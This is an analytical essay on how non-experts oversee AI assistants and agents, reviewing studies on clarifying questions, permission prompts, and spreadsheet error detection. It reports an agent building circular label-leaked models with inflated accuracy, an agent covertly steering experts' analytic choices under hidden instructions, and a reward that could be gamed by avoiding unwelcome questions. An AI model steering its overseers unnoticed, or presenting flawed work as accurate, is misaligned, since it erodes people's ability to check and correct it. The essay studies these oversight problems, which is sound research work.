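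The students had automatic tests that showed when they had failed. Most people who ask an AI system for help don't, and a better request is less useful if they can't recognise a better answer. Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024), in *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, gave 16 people without AI expertise two GPT-4 assistants to help with PowerPoint and Excel. One assistant suggested ways to improve each prompt and drew on the software's documentation. Its answers were more accurate and relevant, but participants didn't notice the difference. They often followed wrong instructions word for word, and many failed to finish the tasks.

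### What stronger models have changed

The models in these studies are now old, and newer ones cope much better with casual wording. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that elaborate prompting techniques may become obsolete as models improve, and that people may eventually need only to write clear instructions. It tested this only on mathematical word problems, which contain everything needed to solve them. The tests therefore couldn't show whether stronger models also compensate for information the user leaves out.

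*How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes prompting as a skill that can challenge experienced users. But its example fits the idea that wording now matters less than information. It improves a question about the best time to visit Paris by telling the model to act as a travel guide and adding that the user loves the off-season. The preference is surely the more useful addition, since no model could have guessed it.

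Knowledge of the subject can still make a large difference. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 40 tasks in which a model has to convince a checker of a mathematical claim through a series of exchanges. The model passed 9 tasks with the baseline prompt and 22 with a prompt that explained how the problem was constructed and suggested a strategy, as an expert might. The improvement is unsurprising because the expert prompt included part of the solution, but a non-expert could not have written that prompt.

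Sometimes only the user knows the missing information. *RealSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on realistic requests, advises people who report a bug to say how the program should behave, and people who want a new feature to say why they want it. Neither requires much programming knowledge. Users may leave these details out because they don't realise they matter, or because they haven't decided what they want.

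A system can respond to a vague request by asking a question, stating an assumption and carrying on, or carrying on without noticing the vagueness. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies research agents' responses this way. Stating an assumption requires little effort from the user, but it helps only if the user understands the assumption. The marketing manager would learn nothing from "I assumed the observations are exchangeable", but might well object to "I assumed the order of the weeks doesn't matter".

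Current agents seldom ask questions when they should. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. The users left out details mostly in tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of those cases. Of the 609 questions asked across all models and tasks, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and the rest were irrelevant.

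Asking the user questions also didn't consistently help. Across runs of the same task, four models scored higher when they asked a question than when they didn't, and five scored lower. This was partly because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task and 9% contradicted it. Real users might give better answers, or they might change their minds just as often.

Choosing questions more carefully may help. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method for coding agents that generates programs under different possible answers to a question and runs them. If the programs behave the same way, the agent doesn't need to ask. On all four agents tested, the method identified the important questions better than the alternatives it was compared with. The user also has to be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that answerable questions tend to be about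 behaviour the user can observe, such as what should happen after a click, rather than the program's internal state. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results further and sometimes made them worse, though here too the users were simulated.

### A tree of questions

Zhou and colleagues' method, Scalable Interactive Oversight, has the system interview the user before it does any work. The interview turns a short request for a website into a product requirements document, which describes in detail what developers should build.

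Suppose someone types "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system draws up a tree of decisions with five main branches: the product's purpose, its core functions, general requirements such as speed, business rules, and user experience design. Each branch divides into smaller topics, such as how to display a recipe. The system goes through these topics one at a time and finishes each branch before starting the next.

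For each topic, the system asks mostly closed questions, which users answer by choosing or ranking options. In a session about a university website, for example, the system listed possible aims. The user chose helping visitors find information, giving access to internal systems and building the university's image, but not attracting applicants.

Users can also answer "don't care" if a question doesn't matter to them, or "don't know" if they don't understand it. The distinction is useful because someone who doesn't care about the shape of a button can safely leave it to the system, while a shop owner who doesn't know how to encrypt passwords may still care very much whether customers' passwords leak.

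After each topic, the system briefly summarizes the user's preferences, adds the summary to a running record, and revises the rest of the tree to fit. If the recipe site is only for one family, the system could drop later questions about advertising. After the last topic, a model writes the requirements document from the record. An answer here can change which questions come next, unlike in the earlier ten-question calculation, so a mistake near the start can affect much of the document.

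### How much the questions helped

To test the method, Zhou and colleagues had to know what each user wanted. They had language models write requirements documents for real websites and treated each document as a user's true intention. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, played a non-expert with that intention and answered the system's questions. A language model then judged how many of the intended requirements appeared in the document that came out of the interview:

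alignment score = requirements satisfied ÷ all intended requirements

The researchers compared the interview with ordinary free-form chat and with commercial coding tools on 37 test cases.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool | Free-form chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 (Codex) | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 (Claude Code) | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 (Gemini CLI) | 0.359 | 0.554 |

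The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 54%, which also appears in the conference version, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. This figure compares the method with free-form chat on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the score rose from 0.359 to 0.554. The improvement was about 19% over Gemini CLI and about 4% over Claude Code.

Even these smaller gains come from a comparison that should have strongly favored the method, because the coding tools received only the opening request and had no user to question. With Claude, a whole interview scored only 0.021 higher than the coding tool, which had to guess. Free-form chat scored lower than the coding tool with both Claude and Gemini, so more conversation doesn't by itself bring a document closer to what the user wants.

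The overall scores for chat also look oddly low. For the coding tools, the overall score is almost exactly the average of the scores for the document's five parts, but for chat with GPT-5, the parts average 0.569 and the overall score is 0.503. The tree of questions still beats chat by the part averages, but its lead is 18% instead of 33% with GPT-5, and 31% instead of 54% with Gemini (0.528 against 0.403).

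The researchers separately tested which features of the interview helped, using only the first two parts of the document. Closed questions alone improved the score for core functions by 4.7%. Closed questions combined with a tree of preferences, which a smaller model kept up to date, improved it by 11.7%. Remembering and using earlier answers therefore seems to matter at least as much as making each question easy.

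The improvement carried over to websites that Claude Opus 4.5 built from the documents. A language model gave the sites based on interviews an alignment score of 0.656, compared with 0.338 for those based on documents written without interaction. Human judges also preferred the interview-based sites, though they scored only the sites that ran.

The greatest uncertainty is how well simulated users represent real ones. Zhou and colleagues gave human annotators the intended documents and asked them to answer 272 of the system's questions. The annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, so even people who could look up the user's intention often disagreed about which answer it implied. Where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time. Claude and GPT-5 were worse at playing non-experts because they failed to say "don't care" or "don't know".

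Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases, using requirements the researchers supplied. The documents matched those requirements more closely as the person answered more questions, and the person said the system allowed "detailed and in-depth control". The study didn't compare the system with ordinary chat, and a test with one person can't show how results vary between users.

### Training on "don't care"

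The same answers can also train the interviewer. Instead of having non-experts rate finished documents, Zhou and colleagues penalised the system for asking questions that the user didn't care about:

user reward = −(number of "don't care" answers ÷ number of exchanges)

An interview with 3 such answers in 12 exchanges gets a reward of −0.25, and one with none gets 0. The researchers trained a fairly small open model (Qwen3-30B-A3B) to ask the questions, and simulated users answered them.

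Training on this signal alone raised the average alignment score from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards for how well the results matched the intended document raised it to 0.559. The researchers call this an expert reward, but it came from a language model that could see the hidden intention, which wouldn't be available with a real user.

The gain from user signals alone may be even smaller. Another table in the paper gives the starting score as 0.532, which matches the average of the scores for the document's five parts and would reduce the gain to 0.004. The system trained on only two of those parts, and both improved, with core functions rising from 0.554 to 0.590. But scores fell for two of the three parts it had not trained on. When GPT-5 updated the tree and wrote the document, the average rose from 0.616 to 0.629 with user signals and to 0.659 with both kinds of reward. The gain from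 user signals is encouraging, but at about 0.01 it is weak evidence that non-experts' answers alone can guide a stronger model.

A system could also reduce "don't care" answers without learning what matters. It could earn a good reward by asking about colours and logos, on which almost everyone has an opinion, while avoiding dull questions about data retention. The formula doesn't penalise "don't know" answers, so it doesn't directly reward the system for making hard questions easier to understand.

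### Finding preferences or planting them

A system that offers options may create the preferences it then records. In the real user's session on a tool for monitoring website speed, for example, the system marked some options as "recommended" and told the user to choose those if unsure. The user accepted the recommendations on how sensitive the alerts should be and how to define a slow page, but overrode the one on which regions to cover, so they evidently had a view about regions. The other two answers may have been real preferences or just ways to get past the questions, but the system could record both answers as things the user wanted.

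People are probably most open to such influence in fields they don't know. Subramonyam and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people become attached to early ideas and explore fewer alternatives. They suggest that this fixation may be stronger in people with less developed intentions, because they know less about what a good result could look like. The wording of an interface can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that seeing a single restatement could change the grammar and vocabulary of a person's next requests. This is useful when it helps someone learn to use the tool, but it also shows how readily people adopt what a system shows them.

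Accumulating preferences makes the problem worse. If the marketing manager accepts "smallest average error (recommended)" early on, later questions may build on that aim and leave out the cost of a disastrous December. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify early misunderstandings and settle on the wrong objective, and say it isn't meant for safety-critical work.

In its simplest form, though, the objection would also apply to architects, who ask clients about things the clients have never considered. A client who starts to care about wheelchair access after such a question hasn't necessarily been manipulated. Many preferences don't exist in any detail until someone has to choose, and a system that recorded only what users wanted beforehand would be of little help to people who don't know what is possible. The test should be whether users would still want the same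 thing after seeing reasonable alternatives and understanding the consequences.

The main experiment can't show whether a system's questions change what people want, because its simulated users had a fixed intention from the start. A question could still lead them to a wrong answer. Training on "don't care" answers has a similar problem, because a system earns the same reward for discovering that someone cares about a feature as for persuading them to care.

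An experiment with real users could more directly separate what people want from what the system suggests. Researchers could ask people to write down what they want before the interview, then randomly vary the order of the options and which one is labelled "recommended". If people's choices mostly followed the label, the system would be recording its own suggestions. Designers could already reduce this risk by recording "accepted the default" separately from "chose this", and by asking about the defaults again once the user has seen a draft.

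## Supervising an agent while it works

An agent makes many decisions that the user never discussed with it. If a marketing manager asks for a sales forecast, the agent may open the company's sales folder, install a statistics package, drop the weeks with missing figures, write and run several programs, and draft a slide for the board, all in a few minutes. The manager can supervise it in several ways that require different knowledge: approving a plan before the work starts, granting or refusing permission for particular actions, watching, interrupting, and accepting or rejecting the result.

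| What the overseer does | Domain expertise | Operating skill |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan | Seeing that a step is wrong or missing | Asking for a plan detailed enough to judge |
| Grants permissions | Usually little | Knowing what a command can reach and whether anyone can undo it |
| Watches | Recognising a doubtful choice | Knowing where in the agent's log such choices appear |
| Interrupts | Knowing what to correct | Stopping early and redirecting without losing good work |
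| Accepts the result | Judging whether it is right | Getting the agent to show how it got there |

Non-experts can miss mistakes in an agent's plan even though it is written in ordinary English. "Test the model on a random 20% of rows" sounds as harmless as "save the chart as a PDF", and only someone who knows not to split time-ordered data at random would object to it. Permission requests can be harder to understand than to decide on. The manager needs no statistics to decide whether an agent may send the customer list to an outside service, but does need to recognise that a particular command would send it.

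Supervising most real work takes both domain expertise and skill in operating the agent. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who hands over a data analysis and needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. Judging the methods takes domain expertise, while tracing the files mostly takes operating skill.

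People usually make the broad decisions and leave the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using a language model to identify from the transcripts who made each decision. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write).

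Some important decisions fall on the border of this division of labour, which otherwise seems sensible. For example, testing a forecast on randomly picked weeks is a choice of approach, but an agent usually makes it partway through writing a program, where the user is unlikely to find it. On average, each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and a typical session had about four instructions. Reading all of that output at 240 words a minute would take about 40 minutes per session.

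### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code asks before every action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%.

A hypothetical example illustrates why people stop reading permission prompts. Suppose an agent asks permission 40 times a session, the user spends five seconds on each request, and one request in a thousand would do harm. On average, the user would meet one harmful request every 25 sessions, after spending about 83 minutes on prompts. If the user recognises only one in five harmful requests, preventing one takes nearly seven hours. Someone who turns the prompts off may therefore be making a reasonable bet.

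Users would see far fewer prompts if the agent asked only before actions that nobody can undo. In a separate sample of agents' actions across many companies' products, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a user whose sessions averaged 40 actions would see about one prompt every three sessions, and would have time to read it properly. A non-expert can also answer "may I send this?" far more easily than "may I run this?" followed by a line of code.

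Even well-chosen permission prompts only cover actions, and many of an agent's worst mistakes are choices of method. The program that picks test weeks at random doesn't delete or send anything, so the manager could read every permission request carefully and still approve the program.

Experienced users seem to interrupt the agent instead of approving each action. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent. That may be right, but part of the increase comes from no longer approving each action, since users who do can refuse at the prompt and have little need to interrupt. Not all interruptions are corrections. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent,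 and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The figures also compare newer users with people who kept using the tool for hundreds of sessions, and the two groups probably differed from the start. The figures come overwhelmingly from software work, and they show how supervision changes among people who use a coding agent a lot. That is weak evidence about how a manager who needs a forecast once a quarter would supervise an agent.

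In the data on other products, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Long tasks have too many steps for people to approve one at a time, so people supervise less where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Twenty professionals and a missing column

A study by Ma and colleagues, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, shows how people supervise an agent when it makes a serious mistake in its method. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Each used the same agent (GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The task came from a real hiring test that gave applicants several days.

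The data did not record whether anyone had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. Without guidance, the agent invented one that made the predictions circular, a problem data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might count everyone who works more than 15 hours a week outside normal hours as having left, then train a model to predict leaving from hours worked. The model would almost always be "right" because it only has to recover the agent's rule, but its predictions would provide no information about who resigns. In the researchers' pilot tests, the agent reported accuracy of around 90% or higher for such models.

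Two members of the research team graded the resulting notebooks (documents that combine code, results and explanation). Participants also answered questions about what they had built. Eight of them counted as experts and 12 as novices.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding | 51% | 22% |
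| Could explain which inputs the model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained a model with the circular flaw, among those who trained one | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average. But none of the novices realised that their model was circular, and only two experts did, both data scientists. None of the 11 people who handed in a circular model, including four experts, had noticed the problem.

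Expertise made a clearer difference to participants' understanding than to the work they handed in. The four participants who steered the method themselves and then reviewed the work critically were all experts. They broke the problem into parts and looked at the data before letting the agent build anything. But they ran out of time, and their notebooks were only 16% complete on average. One of the two data scientists who noticed the circularity scored 100% on understanding, though their notebook was 12.5% complete.

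Two designers, by contrast, finished everything but scored zero on understanding. One of them sent only two messages. The first pasted in the whole assignment and asked for a plan, and the second pasted in the list of required outputs and asked whether the prototype included them all. The agent's work passed this check because every required output was there, but the check would not catch a circular model, which also produces an accuracy figure and a chart.

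Three experts also scored zero. One of them split the job among three subagents, looked at none of their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. This participant said, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", and added that they normally worked this way.

Novices who tried harder to supervise the agent did not do much better. One designer spent the whole session asking it thoughtful questions about statistical concepts, built almost nothing, and could not recall the specifics afterwards. Another kept reading the agent's output but admitted being unable to find problems in it. Watching closely helps only people who can recognize a problem, and these novices could not learn to do that in half an hour.

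Participants' feelings were a poor guide to how well they were doing. Those who trusted the agent more at the start tended to be more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better. Before the task, participants said how involved they usually stay when working with AI. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The unfamiliar task may partly explain this.

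Ma and colleagues stress that these findings are tentative, because the study included only 20 people from one company. Participants rated their own expertise through 28 questions about experience, confidence and frequency of use, so an "expert" here is someone who reports a lot of data-science experience. The experts' understanding scores also varied widely. Based on the published averages and spreads, the standard error of the 29-point gap between the groups is roughly 17 points, so the gap could plausibly be due to chance alone. The half-hour limit probably made the trade-off between finishing and understanding more severe, since an expert with a week could have done both.

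### Experts who followed the agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

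The practitioners worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms, and the analysts had to estimate how much it raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it. On the way they faced four choices with no right answer. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
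- compare farms by adjusting for their differences, or by how much each group changed over time
- assess the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled
- count each farm equally or weight farms by how much they produce

A separate coin flip for each analyst and each choice decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

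They went with the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement must have been luck, so it helps to separate out the agent's effect. Let *m* be the share of choices that the agent's preference settled, and suppose people made the remaining choices as they would have anyway. The coin would agree with those half the time, so

share following the agent = *m* + (1 − *m*) ÷ 2

With 86% following, *m* is 0.72, meaning the coin determined nearly three-quarters of the analytical choices. This matches the trial's estimate that the agent's support made people 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option.

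Most analysts had not formed a view before the agent offered one. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Of the analysts who already had a view, 60% switched sides when the agent disagreed with them.

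The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no consistent difference to how much the agent influenced people. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect. But participants followed the agent so often that expertise can't have protected them much.

The analysts' explanations mostly hid the agent's role. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. This wasn't necessarily dishonest, since someone who accepts a good argument can reasonably give it as their reason. But often nobody had weighed both options, and a manager reading the report would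 assume that an analyst had.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but the result fits how such work is done, because the choice of what to measure can largely determine the conclusion before anyone writes it.

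A defender of expertise could object that an analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion lost nothing and saved time, because both options were defensible. The agent also seems to have prevented errors. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, while the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. These differences matter when choosing between an unaided analyst and one with an agent.

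The objection is sound for a single report but weaker when many analysts use the same agent. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned preference, it picked the same four options and made the same recommendation in 91% of runs. If ten teams independently choose how to measure a programme's effect, readers can see from their disagreements how much the answer depends on those choices. If the teams all follow the same agent, they may all agree, and a reader could mistake that for strong evidence.

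The setting also made deference more likely than it might be elsewhere. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and the analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming. An agricultural economist would probably have had a firmer opinion about yield per hectare. Almost a third of the participants had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, although this matters little for an effect as large as 72 points.

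The two studies undermine the view that expertise is enough. The employee model had a definite error, and expertise helped people find it, but only if they used what they knew before the half-hour ran out. The farm analysis had no error to find, so a catch rate would be uninformative, and a reviewer looking for mistakes would pass the work. The analysts needed a view of their own, or at least the habit of asking why a competent colleague might choose differently. They surely knew enough to answer that question, but not many of them asked it.

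Similar results predate AI agents. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers, a very small group, became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. In another experiment, estate agents and students valued houses after researchers had altered the listing prices. The altered prices swayed both groups equally, but most of the estate agents denied it, while the students admitted it.

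### Operating skill as a second expertise

If domain expertise doesn't guarantee good supervision, skill at operating agents might supply what is missing. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe coding", which means describing the software one wants and letting an AI system write it. They surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched another 14 build an application with their own tools. They argue that vibe coding rewards a second kind of expertise, which few people have written down, whereas its promoters say that it lets anyone program.

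Much of this expertise goes into work other than writing code. Developers wrote files of instructions, such as the team's naming rules, that an agent reads automatically at the start of each job. They decided in advance which tasks they would never hand over. Cost also affected which model they used and what code they accepted, since many agents are priced by the amount of text they process. Checking the code took up much of the time that generating it had saved.

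All but one of the 116 respondents said they had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. A single case was enough for a yes, and most developers could say the same about a colleague's code, so the differences between respondents are more informative. Those who read the code carefully showed less automation bias (a tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement) and reported accepting fewer bugs. Respondents tended to understand code better if they had written it or shared a team's conventions, and seniority made little difference. A survey can't establish whether careful reading reduces automation bias and accepted bugs or whether careful people simply do many things well.

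Teams seldom test whether their instruction files work. Latif and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 238 such files, which found that over 99% departed from good practice at least once, with an average of 10.5 departures per file. An unclear rule in one of these files could affect every job the agent does, so a non-expert who downloads one from a public marketplace may benefit from someone else's skill at operating agents or take on their mistakes.

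Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions suggests that users who know the subject get better results from the agent. Sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice at the task reached verified success, which required firm evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Being a programmer by profession mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

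Most of the benefit came from moving beyond the novice stage, which is encouraging for laypeople because a working grasp of a subject is much easier to acquire than mastery. But the analysis can't separate knowledge of the subject from skill at directing an agent. The model that rated users' expertise based its ratings on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who states exactly which rules a program must enforce scores well on all three, both by knowing accounting and by giving clear instructions. The same model family also judged whether the sessions succeeded, so how competent a user sounded may have influenced both ratings.

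People who know the risks of AI-written code may still be unable to act on them. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. The groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and were all aware of its weaknesses, but they differed in how they dealt with them. About 45% of professionals said they always check AI-written code before using it, while non-developers were the only group in which anyone reported never checking. When something broke, less experienced people tended to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault themselves.

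These habits are self-reported, which calls for caution given the novices who overstated their involvement in the attrition study. But similar overstatement here would, if anything, mean that the real gap between the groups is larger. Warnings alone probably won't help non-experts much, because they already know that AI-written code can be faulty but lack a check they can carry out.

### Losing the ability to oversee

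Using agents for a long time may also erode the knowledge people need to supervise them. A person might fail to understand a particular piece of work, fail to learn a new skill, or lose a skill they once had. The evidence is much stronger for the first two than for the last.

In the survey by Latif and colleagues, 93.1% of developers agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they could not explain afterwards. An expert data scientist in the study by Ma and colleagues said that returning to an analysis is much easier for someone who built it from the start. The designer who spent half an hour on conceptual questions and then forgot the answers is a small example of failing to learn. Ma and colleagues cite education research in which people needed about seven rounds of practice to master one component of a skill.

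None of this shows that experts lose skills they once had. To find out, researchers would have to test people without AI before they adopt an agent and again months later, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work by hand. The mammogram experiment found worse performance while the software was running, but that effect could disappear once the software is switched off. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupt more often, but a person could get better at operating an agent while forgetting how to do the work.

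There is still good reason to expect some loss, because better agents give their overseers less practice at finding errors. Suppose someone reviews 50 pieces of an agent's work a week. If 10% contain an error, the reviewer has five chances a week to find one. At 1%, the reviewer has one chance every two weeks, and at 0.1%, one every 20 weeks. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors would find about one a year with the most reliable agent. When the reviewer found nothing, they could hardly tell whether the agent had made no errors or their own attention had declined.

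Researchers and practitioners have proposed several remedies, and the evidence for most of them is indirect.

**Forming a view before asking the agent may help.** KIberblick recommends noting down one's own preference before writing the prompt. In the farm trial, analysts who had already taken a side moved to the agent's side in 60% of disagreements, compared with the 86% who followed it overall. This suggests that a prior view gives some protection, but people who take a position early may just be more stubborn or better informed. To rule that out, a trial would have to randomly assign people to write down their view first. The advice also works only if the person can form a view, which a non-expert often can't.

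**Users can have the agent argue for both options.** Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent influenced people by making the case for only one side, so they suggest that agents present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's opinion first. Many analysts never asked about alternatives, so an agent that waited to be asked would help fewer people. Turner suggests an instruction file that tells the agent to always lay out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This could help non-experts too. The marketing manager may never have thought about how to choose test weeks but could follow an explanation of why the last five weeks might be a fairer test than five random ones. Nobody has measured how much either version reduces deference.

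Ma and colleagues propose that agents work in smaller steps, include compulsory check-ins, and show users what to check. In their study, people who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood the work much better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it. Part of that correlation is almost true by definition, since people tend to know what they themselves decided. Check-ins could become more prompts that people approve without reading, unless each one concerns a choice the person can judge.

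An organisation could keep its overseers in practice by having them do some of the work without an agent. It could also plant known errors in the agent's output and record how many each overseer finds. Doing this regularly would give reviewers of a very reliable agent the practice they otherwise lack, and would show whether their catch rate is falling. The organisation would also have to count false alarms, since an overseer who expects planted errors may start to reject good work. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones agents really make. A circular label, the sort of error that 11 people missed in their own notebooks, would be a better test than a misspelt heading, which is easy to plant and find.

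## Checking a finished result you could not have produced

Often a person sees only an AI system's finished result and a few paragraphs about how the system produced it. The person can still reject the result, but has to find the fault from the explanation alone.

Office workers relied on unchecked calculations long before AI systems produced them. Several decades of spreadsheet research are the best record of how often non-programmers' calculations go wrong and how many of the errors people find.

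### How common the errors were

The number of faulty spreadsheets an audit finds depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditors look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected seven audits of 367 spreadsheets in use at organisations. The auditors found errors in 24% of them overall, but in 91% of the 54 they examined from 1997 onwards, when methods were generally better. Most of the difference comes from a 1992 audit of 273 spreadsheets that counted only errors large enough to increase a tax bill. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets, typically lasting several days each, that found errors in 94%. Companies are unlikely to pay for days of inspection on a trivial spreadsheet, so the share among all spreadsheets may well be lower.

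Even when few cells in a spreadsheet are wrong, the final figure can be likely to be wrong because it depends on many cells. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 participants made errors in about 3.9% of cells. If errors are independent and every cell feeds into the final figure, that rate gives a 63% chance of a wrong final figure with 25 cells and a 98% chance with 100. With an error rate of 1%, the chance is still 63% with 100 cells.

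In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2003) had 35 business students each build a spreadsheet of a two-year income statement and then estimate the chance that they had made an error. The average estimate was 18%, but 86% of the students had made one. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands.

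Part of the problem is that people underestimate how small risks accumulate. In a second experiment, students estimated an average 12.5% chance of an error in any single cell. For a 42-cell spreadsheet, that implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error, but their estimates for the whole spreadsheet were much lower. Their confidence also rose as they worked, probably because they noticed and fixed some mistakes. Panko compares this to a simulator study in which ships' officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and grew more confident each time they avoided a collision.

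### What inspectors caught and missed

People who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell for errors miss many of them. Across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, the average catch rate was 60%. In one of these experiments, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students working alone caught 63% of the eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. Experience made inspectors faster but didn't help them find more errors.

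The average detection rate combines very different rates for different kinds of error. Panko distinguishes mechanical errors, such as a typing mistake or a formula that points to the wrong cell, from logic errors, where the method is wrong, and omissions, where the author leaves out something the calculation needs. Inspectors caught nearly 90% of mechanical errors in short formulas, but far fewer logic errors and omissions.

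One of Panko's standard tasks shows why omissions escape notice. Students had to work out a bid for building a wall 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits. Lava rock cost $3 per cubic foot, and students had to add 30% to the total cost. Many forgot to include the number of workers, days or hours.

| | Correct | Second worker forgotten |
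|---|---|---|
| Labour | $576 | $288 |
| Rock | $720 | $720 |
| Total cost | $1,296 | $1,008 |
| Bid | $1,684.80 | $1,310.40 |

Both bids look reasonable, but the job actually costs $1,296, so the lower bid would leave the builder a profit of $14.40 instead of $388.80. Nothing in the faulty spreadsheet is false, and every formula calculates what its label describes. To catch the error, an inspector has to remember that there were two workers.

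Most spreadsheet authors check less carefully than this. They just look over the numbers for whether they seem reasonable. Panko calls this a "whiskey cure", after the popular cold remedy that doesn't work. People who find an error this way feel they are good at finding errors, and those who find none assume there are none. Panko still recommends looking over the numbers, since it takes almost no effort, but recommends further checks as well.

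### What helped people find faults

Working in groups helped a great deal. In Panko's income-statement experiment, 27% of the groups of three produced a faulty spreadsheet, compared with 86% of the students who worked alone. Software companies inspect code in teams for similar reasons. If three people independently catch 40% of errors each, together they catch 78%. But if each has a 10% chance of noticing a particular omission, all three will miss it 73% of the time.

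Telling people how often others had failed may also have helped. Panko told some students, before they began two spreadsheet tasks, that 80% of earlier participants had made errors in one and 40% in the other. Of these students, 25% (about seven of 28) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 7% (two of 27) of those who didn't see the figures. A two-sided test gives p = 0.075, so the effect is uncertain.

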